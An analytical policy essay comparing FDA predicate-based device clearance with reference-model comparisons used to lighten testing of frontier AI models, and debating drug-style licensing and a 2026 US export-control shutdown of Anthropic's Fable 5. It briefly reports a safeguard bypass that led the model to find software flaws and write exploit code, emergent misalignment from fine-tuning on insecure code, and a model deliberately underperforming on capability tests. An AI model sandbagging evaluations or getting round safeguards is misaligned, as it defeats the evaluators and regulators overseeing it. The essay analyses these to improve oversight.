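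Full review doesn't catch everything either. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had been through a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval. Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict which ones would be recalled, although Class I recalls were more common when the main trial had no concurrent comparison group. Nearly three-quarters of the recalls had causes, such as design flaws, that were present before approval. The main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

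So a regulator that replaced every clearance with a full review would still miss many faults. But that study includes only devices that passed, which leaves out the dangerous ones that the FDA turned down or that manufacturers dropped after a bad trial. Keeping those off the market is a large part of the purpose of a review. The quality of the trial matters too. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who studied the metal hip, said in a statement from UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial.

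Recalls are also an imperfect surrogate for harm. A device can injure people for years without being recalled, and Zargar and Carr note that a recall rarely follows when a manufacturer stops selling a flawed mesh. Poor reporting could keep the recall rate low and falsely reassure a regulator who judged the 510(k) route by that rate alone.

### What equivalence can establish

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, to review the 510(k) route, then nearly 35 years old. The main conclusion of the institute's committee, which reported in 2011, was that the route was "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices", with some exceptions, and could not be made to evaluate them while equivalence remained the standard.

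The argument rests on the logic of clearance and doesn't depend on recall rates. The FDA and the Supreme Court agreed that clearance finds only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The predicate was usually cleared the same way, and the chain leads back to devices from before 1976. Expert panels sorted those devices into risk classes by type, but neither the panels nor the FDA checked whether each one was safe or worked, and later comparisons can't supply that missing evidence.

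The committee also doubted that the comparison was much of an obstacle. About 15% of the submissions decided between 2005 and 2007 involved new technology, and the FDA found 99.5% of those devices equivalent. A rate that high could mean either that manufacturers apply only when they expect to succeed or that reviewers accept nearly anything.

The Institute of Medicine complained that nobody had collected good enough information to know whether cleared devices were dangerous. It saw no public-health crisis and thought that decades of use gave at least some confidence in the older types. It also couldn't tell whether the clearance route helped or hindered innovation. It recommended that the FDA gather the information needed to design a replacement with checks before and after sale, and that Congress then enact it.

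FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that the FDA and the industry disagreed. FDAnews' *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations* (2011) reported that by the end of that year the agency had drafted new guidance on how to judge equivalence, which appeared to settle that the route would stay. In 2018 the FDA promised to strengthen and modernise the programme, and it has since drafted guidance on when manufacturers should supply data from patients. Abolishing the equivalence standard would take an act of Congress.

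The committee's logic is hard to fault, but its remedy would be expensive for simple products, whose long record of use already supplies some of the evidence missing from the original classification. Past use provides much less evidence about a new combination of parts, or about an implant whose failures take years to appear, and the FDA has most reason to ask for evidence about the device itself in these cases.

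### Medical AI

Manufacturers now use the same route for software that reads scans or warns of illness. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, 96% of them through 510(k). Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024.

Kim argues that equivalence makes no sense for machine learning, because a model's behaviour depends on statistical patterns in its training data and not on a design that a reviewer can inspect. Two models can have the same purpose and overall accuracy but fail on different patients. Suppose an old model and a new one are tested on 1,000 patients with cancer, and each misses 100 cases. The old model misses 10% in every group of patients, while the new one misses 8% in a group of 900 and 28% in the remaining 100. The models look equivalent overall, but in the smaller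 group the new one misses nearly three times as many cancers.

Kim would rather have the FDA regulate medical AI as it regulates drugs, or set up a separate centre for it. Neither is needed in this example, because a reviewer who asked for results from each group would see the difference, and the FDA can already request such data under the fifth question. Software that looks for one disease in one kind of scan is in some ways easier to check than a hip implant, since the manufacturer can run it on thousands of past scans for which doctors know the diagnosis.

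Past scans may not resemble the ones a hospital takes next year, so a better test is to run the software on new patients as they arrive. AI-enabled devices that had no such test before clearance are more likely to be recalled, according to Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*. As with recalled predicates, this doesn't prove that skipping the test caused the recalls, because a company that skips it may be careless in other ways. But the test does measure how well the software works on patients, and comparing two product descriptions doesn't.

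## Clearing a new AI model by comparison with an earlier one

Developers of general-purpose AI models also use comparisons with earlier products to decide how much testing a new one needs. To check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic can run automated tests, ask experts to probe the model, or hold an uplift trial, which compares how far volunteers get on a task with and without the model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it ran only the automated tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, this was because Opus 5 "does not push the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos 5.

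Mythos 5 was the *reference model*, an AI model that a developer has already assessed and compares a new one with to justify a lighter assessment. This can save a lot of wasted effort, since a trial with volunteers is unlikely to reveal much about a model weaker than one already studied. But the developer has to be right that the new model is weaker, and the evidence on Opus 5 was mixed:

| Biology test | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
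|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 59% against 56% (experts average 22%) |
| Designing RNA sequences | About equal or slightly better |
| The same task, with earlier graded attempts to learn from | Slightly worse on nearly every measure |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | Equal or better |
| A 24-hour project to design 30 proteins | Mythos 5 delivered all 30, and neither run of Opus 5 did |

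Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was stronger overall, partly because Opus 5 tended to check its own work excessively. That may be true, but the protein project compared one run of Mythos 5 with two runs of an early version of Opus 5, too few to tell skill from luck. A user might also be able to fix the excessive checking with better instructions.

### The European rule

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes this kind of comparison. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it.

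*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) illustrates the purpose with the example of a developer that releases a large model and two smaller ones together. If the developer can show that the large model is safe and gives the smaller ones similar protections, it can spend most of its effort on the large model.

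The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, which generally rules out a competitor's closed model. Finally, the developer must have no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

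The exception for older models resembles the one for medical devices sold before 1976, since nobody has to show that the older models were safe. The exception matters less for new frontier models, which should score well above any model from early 2025.

To clear the new model, the developer has to establish that:

- it doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
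- the new model scores no higher than the reference on suitable quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the two, for instance in their design or safeguards, is likely to raise the risk materially.

The developer may ignore a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk, but it has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty. This leaves a lot of room for judgement. For example, Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5 on virology. If Anthropic had used this rule with Mythos 5 as the reference, Opus 5 would have failed the benchmark test on a strict reading, but passed if Anthropic considered the gain minor.

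A model that passes has fewer duties attached to it:

| What the developer normally owes | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| An updated report every six months on its most capable models | Not required if the model passes for every risk |
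| A public summary of the report, where this helps to reduce risk | Not required |
| Its own risk assessment, a first report to the AI Office and reports of serious incidents | Still required |

Losing the outside evaluators is the most serious of these changes. The developer chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, then judges whether its own model passes. If it decides the model passes, it no longer has to use outside evaluators, who are the most likely to find a mistake. It still has to send the AI Office a written justification, but this helps only if the office has the staff to check it.

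Another clause exempts a developer from the Code's security measures for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is easier to defend, because someone who stole the model would gain little.

### Can a cleared model become a reference?

Small differences between models can add up if each cleared model may serve as the reference for the next. The Code doesn't expressly address this, but it normally requires a reference model to have completed the full risk assessment. If a comparison later no longer holds, the developer must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment (Samwald et al.). This implies that a model cleared by comparison hasn't completed the assessment and can't yet be a reference.

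The Code's text better supports the stricter reading, that a model has not completed the full process if its developer used the exemptions. A developer could reply that the exemptions are part of the process, so the model has completed everything the Code requires. But this looser reading would allow the kind of chain of comparisons that led medical device makers from a drug test to a cancer test. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

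### How large a step counts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also relies on comparison with earlier models. Under the policy, the company publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis of a new public model only if it decides that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

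An analysis in a system card counts for this purpose, so each release can raise the baseline against which the next one is compared. The regular reports limit this problem because they must cover every public model, however small the steps between them. But the policy requires outside review of a report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

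The choice of reference model can change the result. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tests but only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview. A company could therefore present Mythos 5 as a small step by comparing it with Mythos Preview, or as a breakthrough by comparing it with Opus 4.8.

Developers can use comparisons with earlier models to choose a new model's safeguards as well as its tests. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Developers can't make this argument for every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model, describes the model as an advance on all earlier models in coding and several other skills.

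Developers used to set numerical thresholds for how much a model could change before it needed new tests. They often measured the change in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Until early 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase over the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

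METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still uses a doubling of training compute as a trigger for light tests during development, along with other triggers such as giving the model new tools. A multiple is easier to check than a word like "significantly", but training compute is a poor guide when a developer improves a finished model by giving it better tools or more computing time per answer.

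Some companies also compare their models with competitors' models, and may argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger if others already offer something similar. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told companies that clauses allowing them to proceed because of a competitor's unsafe model were for exceptional circumstances only, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such a comparison can't show that a model is safe, because the competitor's model may be dangerous too.

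### Ten small steps

Suppose a fully assessed model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capability. The developer then makes ten releases, each scoring two points more than the last, and it may skip the full assessment when a model is close enough to its reference. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the choice of reference:

| Reference | Rise allowed | Releases that need a full assessment | Largest rise without one |
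|---|---|---|---|
| The previous release | 2 points | None | 20 points |
| The original model | 2 points | 2 to 10 | 2 points |
| The last fully assessed model | 2 points | 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 2 points |
| The last fully assessed model | 6 points | 4 and 8 | 6 points |

The first rule leads to predicate creep. Every comparison was correct, but the tenth release scores 60 and nobody has fully assessed any model since the original. The last rule allows a step three times as large, but no model can score more than six points beyond one that the developer has fully assessed. It also requires only two full assessments in ten releases, so using a fixed reference needn't add much work.

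Even a difference of two percentage points can matter, depending on what the test measures. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 50 steps in a row and an AI agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time. It will complete about 8% of its attacks (0.95^50). If its success rate per step rises to 97%, it will complete about 22%.

### When chance hides a real increase

Scores also vary by chance. Suppose the old model can solve 40% of all questions of a certain kind and the new one 46%, and each answers 200 of them. The difference between their scores has a standard error of

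√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.46 × 0.54/200) = 0.049

or 4.9 points. By the usual standard, the difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, about 9.7 points. The new model's measured lead will fall short of that 77% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant difference", although the dangerous capability has risen by six points. With only 50 questions, it could do so 91% of the time, so a rule based on significance rewards developers for testing less.

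Drug researchers avoid this with a *non-inferiority margin* when they want to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. Before the trial, they fix the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval is better than that limit. For a dangerous capability, the margin is the largest acceptable rise in the score, and the upper end of the interval has to be below it. With a margin of five points, the two rules can give opposite answers:

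| Questions per model | Measured rise | 95% interval | "No significant difference" | Five-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 points | −4 to 16 | Pass | Fail |
| 1,500 | 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 | Pass | Pass |
| 20,000 | 2 points | 1 to 3 | Fail | Pass |

With a margin, uncertainty counts against the developer, so the developer has a reason to test more. If the two models are equally capable and each answers 1,500 questions, the new one has about an 80% chance of passing. A new model that is really six points more capable than the earlier one will pass less than 1% of the time. The developer may need fewer questions if it compares the models' answers question by question.

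If the virology test given to Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had 300 questions, the interval for the difference in their scores would run from about five points lower for Opus 5 to 11 points higher. The result wouldn't show that Opus 5 was stronger, but it also couldn't rule out a large increase.

Choosing the margin is partly a value judgement, but it also requires some idea of how much harm a point on the test represents, which can't be learned from an unvalidated evaluation. A margin also doesn't prevent gradual decline if the reference keeps changing. Drug statisticians use the term *biocreep* for a series of new drugs that are each slightly worse than the one before but still within the margin.

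The Code is closer to a margin than to a significance test, because it allows only a "negligible" margin of error and mentions sample size and statistical power as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it gives no figures. Taken literally, its requirement that a new model score no higher on any benchmark would also exclude many harmless models. A model exactly as capable as its reference has only about a 3% chance of scoring lower on all of five independent benchmarks.

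### Agreeing on changes in advance

When makers of medical AI apply to the FDA to sell a device, they can include a plan for some of its later updates. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those updates without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain.

The plan describes the changes and includes a protocol for how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

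Suppose the manufacturer of a hypothetical program that looks for skin cancer in photographs plans to retrain it for new phone cameras. Its protocol might require a test on 2,000 photographs that are new to the program, and forbid the update if the program misses more than one additional cancer in every 100. The impact assessment might cover whether improving results on new phones makes results worse for people with darker skin. If the manufacturer later wanted the program to look for a different disease, it would have to apply again.

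These plans could have sped up predicate creep, because a manufacturer could make several updates and then use the latest version as the predicate for its next device. Congress prevented this in the same 2022 act that reformed accelerated approval. When a predicate has a change control plan, the FDA compares the new device only with the version it originally cleared, without any of the planned changes. This makes sense because the FDA reviewed that version, while perhaps only the manufacturer has checked the later ones.

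The EU's Code already has something like the first part of such a plan. Developers have to tell the AI Office in broad terms how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. But they don't have to agree on tests and pass marks for those versions in advance. If a developer makes a change that materially undermines its case for a model's safety, it has to finish a new full assessment before releasing the change.

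A change control plan could work for routine updates, such as a cheaper version that has to stay within set margins of the assessed model. It wouldn't work for a new generation of models, because the developer can't predict what a large training run will produce.

### Using the same test again

A developer that updates its model often may be tempted to reuse the same test questions. Suppose it tries 20 versions of an update, each of which complies with 10% of harmful requests. On a test of 200 requests, chance alone will make the best version appear to comply with only about 6%. If the developer ships that version and reports its score, the update will look like an improvement over an earlier model that also complies with 10%.

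Picking the highest score is less of a problem on a test of dangerous capability, where it would, if anything, overstate the danger. Anthropic, for example, tested several versions of Opus 5 on biology and reported the highest score on each test.

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers will look more dangerous than it is on a test of weapons knowledge, and may look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The Code suggests canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers put in test files so they can find and remove copies from the training data. Developers can also keep the test private. For example, Anthropic's RNA and virus-shell tests used unpublished sequences from Dyno Therapeutics.

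An old test can also become too easy. If two models score 98%, they look equivalent even if one is far better at harder tasks. Anthropic added two measures to its RNA test because they separated its newest models more clearly, and kept the original pass marks so it could still compare new results with earlier ones.

AI developers have an advantage over device makers because they can keep an old model and run it on a new test alongside its successor. This lets them replace the test questions while keeping the old model as a fixed reference. A manufacturer of surgical mesh can't so easily put its 1975 product through a new trial, because surgeons would have to implant it in people.

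### Small changes with large effects

A comparison also fails if the developer overlooks a small technical change that matters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two forms of the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, software called a classifier detected cyber requests and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Switching off the classifier would have produced a far more capable hacking tool without altering the model. A developer therefore has to compare the safeguards as well as the models.

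Safeguards can change even when a developer describes them as similar. Opus 5 had the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that every user could now ask it to find flaws in source code. Anthropic made this change to help defenders and still blocked searches for flaws in finished programs, which attackers more often need. The change may well be sensible, but Fable 5's record can't show how people will use the new permission.

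Under the Code, further training, more computing power during use and access to more tools may require a new assessment. Further training can have effects that a developer wouldn't think to test for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, a change that a comparison of coding scores would have missed.

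A lower score can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous capability and deliberately does badly will pass the Code's benchmark comparison more easily than one that does its best. The Code requires developers to guard against this in their full evaluations, but quick benchmarks alone are unlikely to reveal it. Developers could add a few of the harder tests to each comparison, chosen at random so that nobody can prepare the model for them.

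Unlike most recalled devices, an AI model that turns out to be unsafe can no longer serve as a reference. A developer that cleared a new model by comparison with it then has six months to find another reference or carry out the assessments it skipped. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, the developer could replace the new model before that deadline. The AI Office could ask for the missing assessments within weeks and have the developer restrict the model's riskiest uses until they are done.

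## How far drug-style approval fits frontier AI

Under the EU's Code, a developer normally decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release and sends the AI Office its reasons. A drug company has to run trials, give the FDA the results and wait for permission to sell. Researchers, politicians and some heads of AI companies have proposed requiring this kind of approval for frontier models.

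In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the drug-style model *approval regulation*. The regulator requires a company to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go further with it.

Approval regulation needs both required tests and a veto over release. Without the veto, a government can learn that a product is dangerous but can't stop it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, for example, made some developers report test results but gave no one the power to refuse a release. If a government has a veto but doesn't specify tests, companies don't know what evidence would satisfy it. When a licence depends on specified tests, companies run more of them than they otherwise would, and run them in the way the regulator wants.

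Drug companies also want to keep the regulator's trust because they earn most from their newest products. AI companies depend on new models too, so they should have the same incentive.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

Approval works best for a product that stays the same. A drug's molecule is identical in every pill, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients. But customers retrain AI models and connect them to new tools, and either change can alter the risks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it unclear when a modified model needs a new approval, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

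A regulator could solve part of this problem by licensing a model together with its safeguards and tools, and agreeing in advance which updates need a new application, as the FDA does for some medical software. This doesn't work for published weights, which anyone can modify.

Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, a model can also be dangerous before its release, because someone could steal it and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs as well as for releases.

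Regulators also know less about what might go wrong with AI than with drugs. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and long experience of its consequences. For AI, some possible harms have no known probability, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They think the lack of well-defined risks may be the most important obstacle to drug-style approval of AI models.

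The objection matters most for catastrophes, where a licence would mean only that the model had passed the tests people had thought of. Even then, it doesn't justify letting developers release what they like, because developers don't know the probabilities either. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

AI risks can also spread far beyond the user. When a country approves a bad drug, most of the victims are its own patients. A model released in one country can attack computers anywhere, so American approval protects Americans only from models from developers the US government can control. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter much more for AI than for drugs.

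National approval could still give defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new American model can find flaws in banking software, and foreign developers will release an equally capable one nine months later. Holding back the American model gives banks up to nine months to fix their software. If a freely available model can already find the same flaws, holding back the new one achieves almost nothing. A regulator therefore needs to know what existing models can do, as well as the new one.

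Strict national rules don't always drive companies to laxer countries and force everyone's standards down. European drug regulators long demanded less than the FDA, accepting weaker experiments, and summaries of data instead of full results. They eventually moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA.

The last difference is the number of parties involved. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public, and the company closest to the users may know the least about the model. In medicine, doctors control much of what happens to a drug after approval, and patients can sue. Similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

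The FDA makes one company, the sponsor, responsible for each application, whether or not that company discovered the drug. A law could do the same for AI models. Such a law would be easier to enforce because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the owners of large data centres could report big training runs. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers, who would be harder to monitor.

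Oversight also takes a lot of people. US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The whole budget would pay for 50 staff at $200,000 each.

### Starting with less than a licence

Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems rule out approval regulation. The FDA started with much weaker powers. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but the government had no veto over new drugs until 1938. While those powers grew, scientists developed much of the pharmacology and statistics that the FDA now relies on.

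Governments could similarly begin by requiring AI developers to register their models and report incidents. They could use what they learn to write standard tests, and later make licences depend on those tests. Standard tests matter because a regulator can't easily combine results from companies that measure different things.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in this gradual approach. Disasters prompted much of the FDA's development, but an AI disaster might be too severe to recover from. Learning from experience is therefore a poor way to handle the harms that lead people to propose licensing, though it suits common harms that people can put right.

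### The argument over licensing

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval from the start, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Any model whose training needs more than a very large amount of computing power would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator a timetable, a forecast of the model's capabilities and its security plans. It can't begin without authorisation.
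2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

The forecast is particularly useful because comparing it with the finished model would show how well anyone can predict what training will produce.

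*Certified Safe* supports the proposal with the record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 across more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people in a type of aircraft the FAA had certified. Aviation regulators also know far more than AI regulators about which tests predict accidents. *Certified Safe* accepts that it will be hard to write a complete list of requirements for AI models and to design reliable experiments for them.

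Its main historical example is Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The 1938 law on drug safety followed. Requiring a licence would not have prevented the deaths unless the regulator had also required a toxicity test.

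The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, values approval partly for the information that companies have to produce to get it (*Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024). This benefit would remain even if the regulator rarely refused a licence.

Opponents doubt that a licence is necessary. Carpenter and Ezell cite Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, among those who would rely on existing tools such as self-regulation and lawsuits. Carpenter and Ezell reply that medicine uses both lawsuits and approval. Lawsuits are also least useful when nobody can trace the harm, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

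The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects a licensing agency to serve the companies it regulates or to punish companies that politicians dislike. Cato thinks this danger is greater for AI because models produce speech. But it considers even the FDA's process better than the one the White House used for AI models in 2026, because the FDA must follow an established procedure and decide on technical grounds.

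### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is above the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

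The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" access. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of essential services protect their systems.

This part of the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. This isn't approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because the government can neither require the tests nor refuse a release.

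The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part in the voluntary scheme, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that the review period may be too short to find the risks. The order also deals mainly with cyber risks, so a model that posed only biological risks might never count as a covered model.

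The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The FDA also writes and applies its own guidance, so combining the two jobs isn't necessarily a fault. But outsiders can read that guidance and argue that the FDA has misapplied it, which they can't do with a classified threshold.

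The federation proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

### The Claude Fable shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

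On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need an export licence to give foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

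The concern arose after researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws once its safeguards were bypassed and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

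If that is right, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep those abilities from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covers only the examples in the report. The government may have worried about what else people could get the model to do. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that no one had found a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour.

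The government has published little about its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said such evaluations were the job of the department's AI testing centre, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one.

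The official who spoke to Axios gave a somewhat different account, saying that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Mythos, not Fable. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. These concerns call for different remedies, because a better safeguard on Fable 5 would not fix a weak government network.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

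Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic says researchers at the government's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The shutdown is hard to explain if the centre thought this of the old safeguards before 12 June.

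We still don't know what the government's evaluation found, whether it was complete when Lutnick sent the letter, or how large a weakness he would have accepted. We also don't know whether he lifted the controls because of the new classifier, work on government networks or Anthropic's promises to cooperate. Without that information, we can't tell whether the shutdown was a wrong hold.

### A veto borrowed from export law

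The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department often uses such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

The directive's legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet covered nearly all foreign nationals. It also casts doubt on whether answering a user's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives the weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

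Kessler told the committee that AI companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Cato calls the result a licensing system in disguise.

That goes a little too far, because the government has a veto of doubtful legality and no required tests. But a veto without known tests lacks much of the benefit of approval regulation. A drug company that fears a refusal can run a better trial, but an AI company that doesn't know what evidence would satisfy the government has more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

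### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official had confirmed this but given no details. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described an exemption for cheaper models with published weights. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the text to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its industry preview.

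The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the White House science office sent the group 132 pages with nearly all the content blacked out. Marcus (2026) reproduced part of this release in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

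On 30 October the government withheld all of another 30 records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), these records include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged communications within government.

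The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was also in difficulty. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a news report summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that centre staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on AI models.

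Critics worry that the White House could tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but Jasanoff's work on advisory committees suggests that people outside government will trust the centre's findings less if they can't see a clear separation between its scientists and the officials who make the decisions.

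### The process beside the FDA's

| | FDA | American review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public laws and guidance, with room for judgement | Classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework |
| Reasons | Published reviews of approved drugs and public proposals to withdraw them | A private letter, then brief testimony |
| Appeal | A hearing before a forced withdrawal | No appeal in the order, which leaves private talks or a lawsuit |
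| Independence | Staff reviewers and outside advisers, whom senior officials can overrule | The NSA director decides, and testing staff reportedly answer to the White House |
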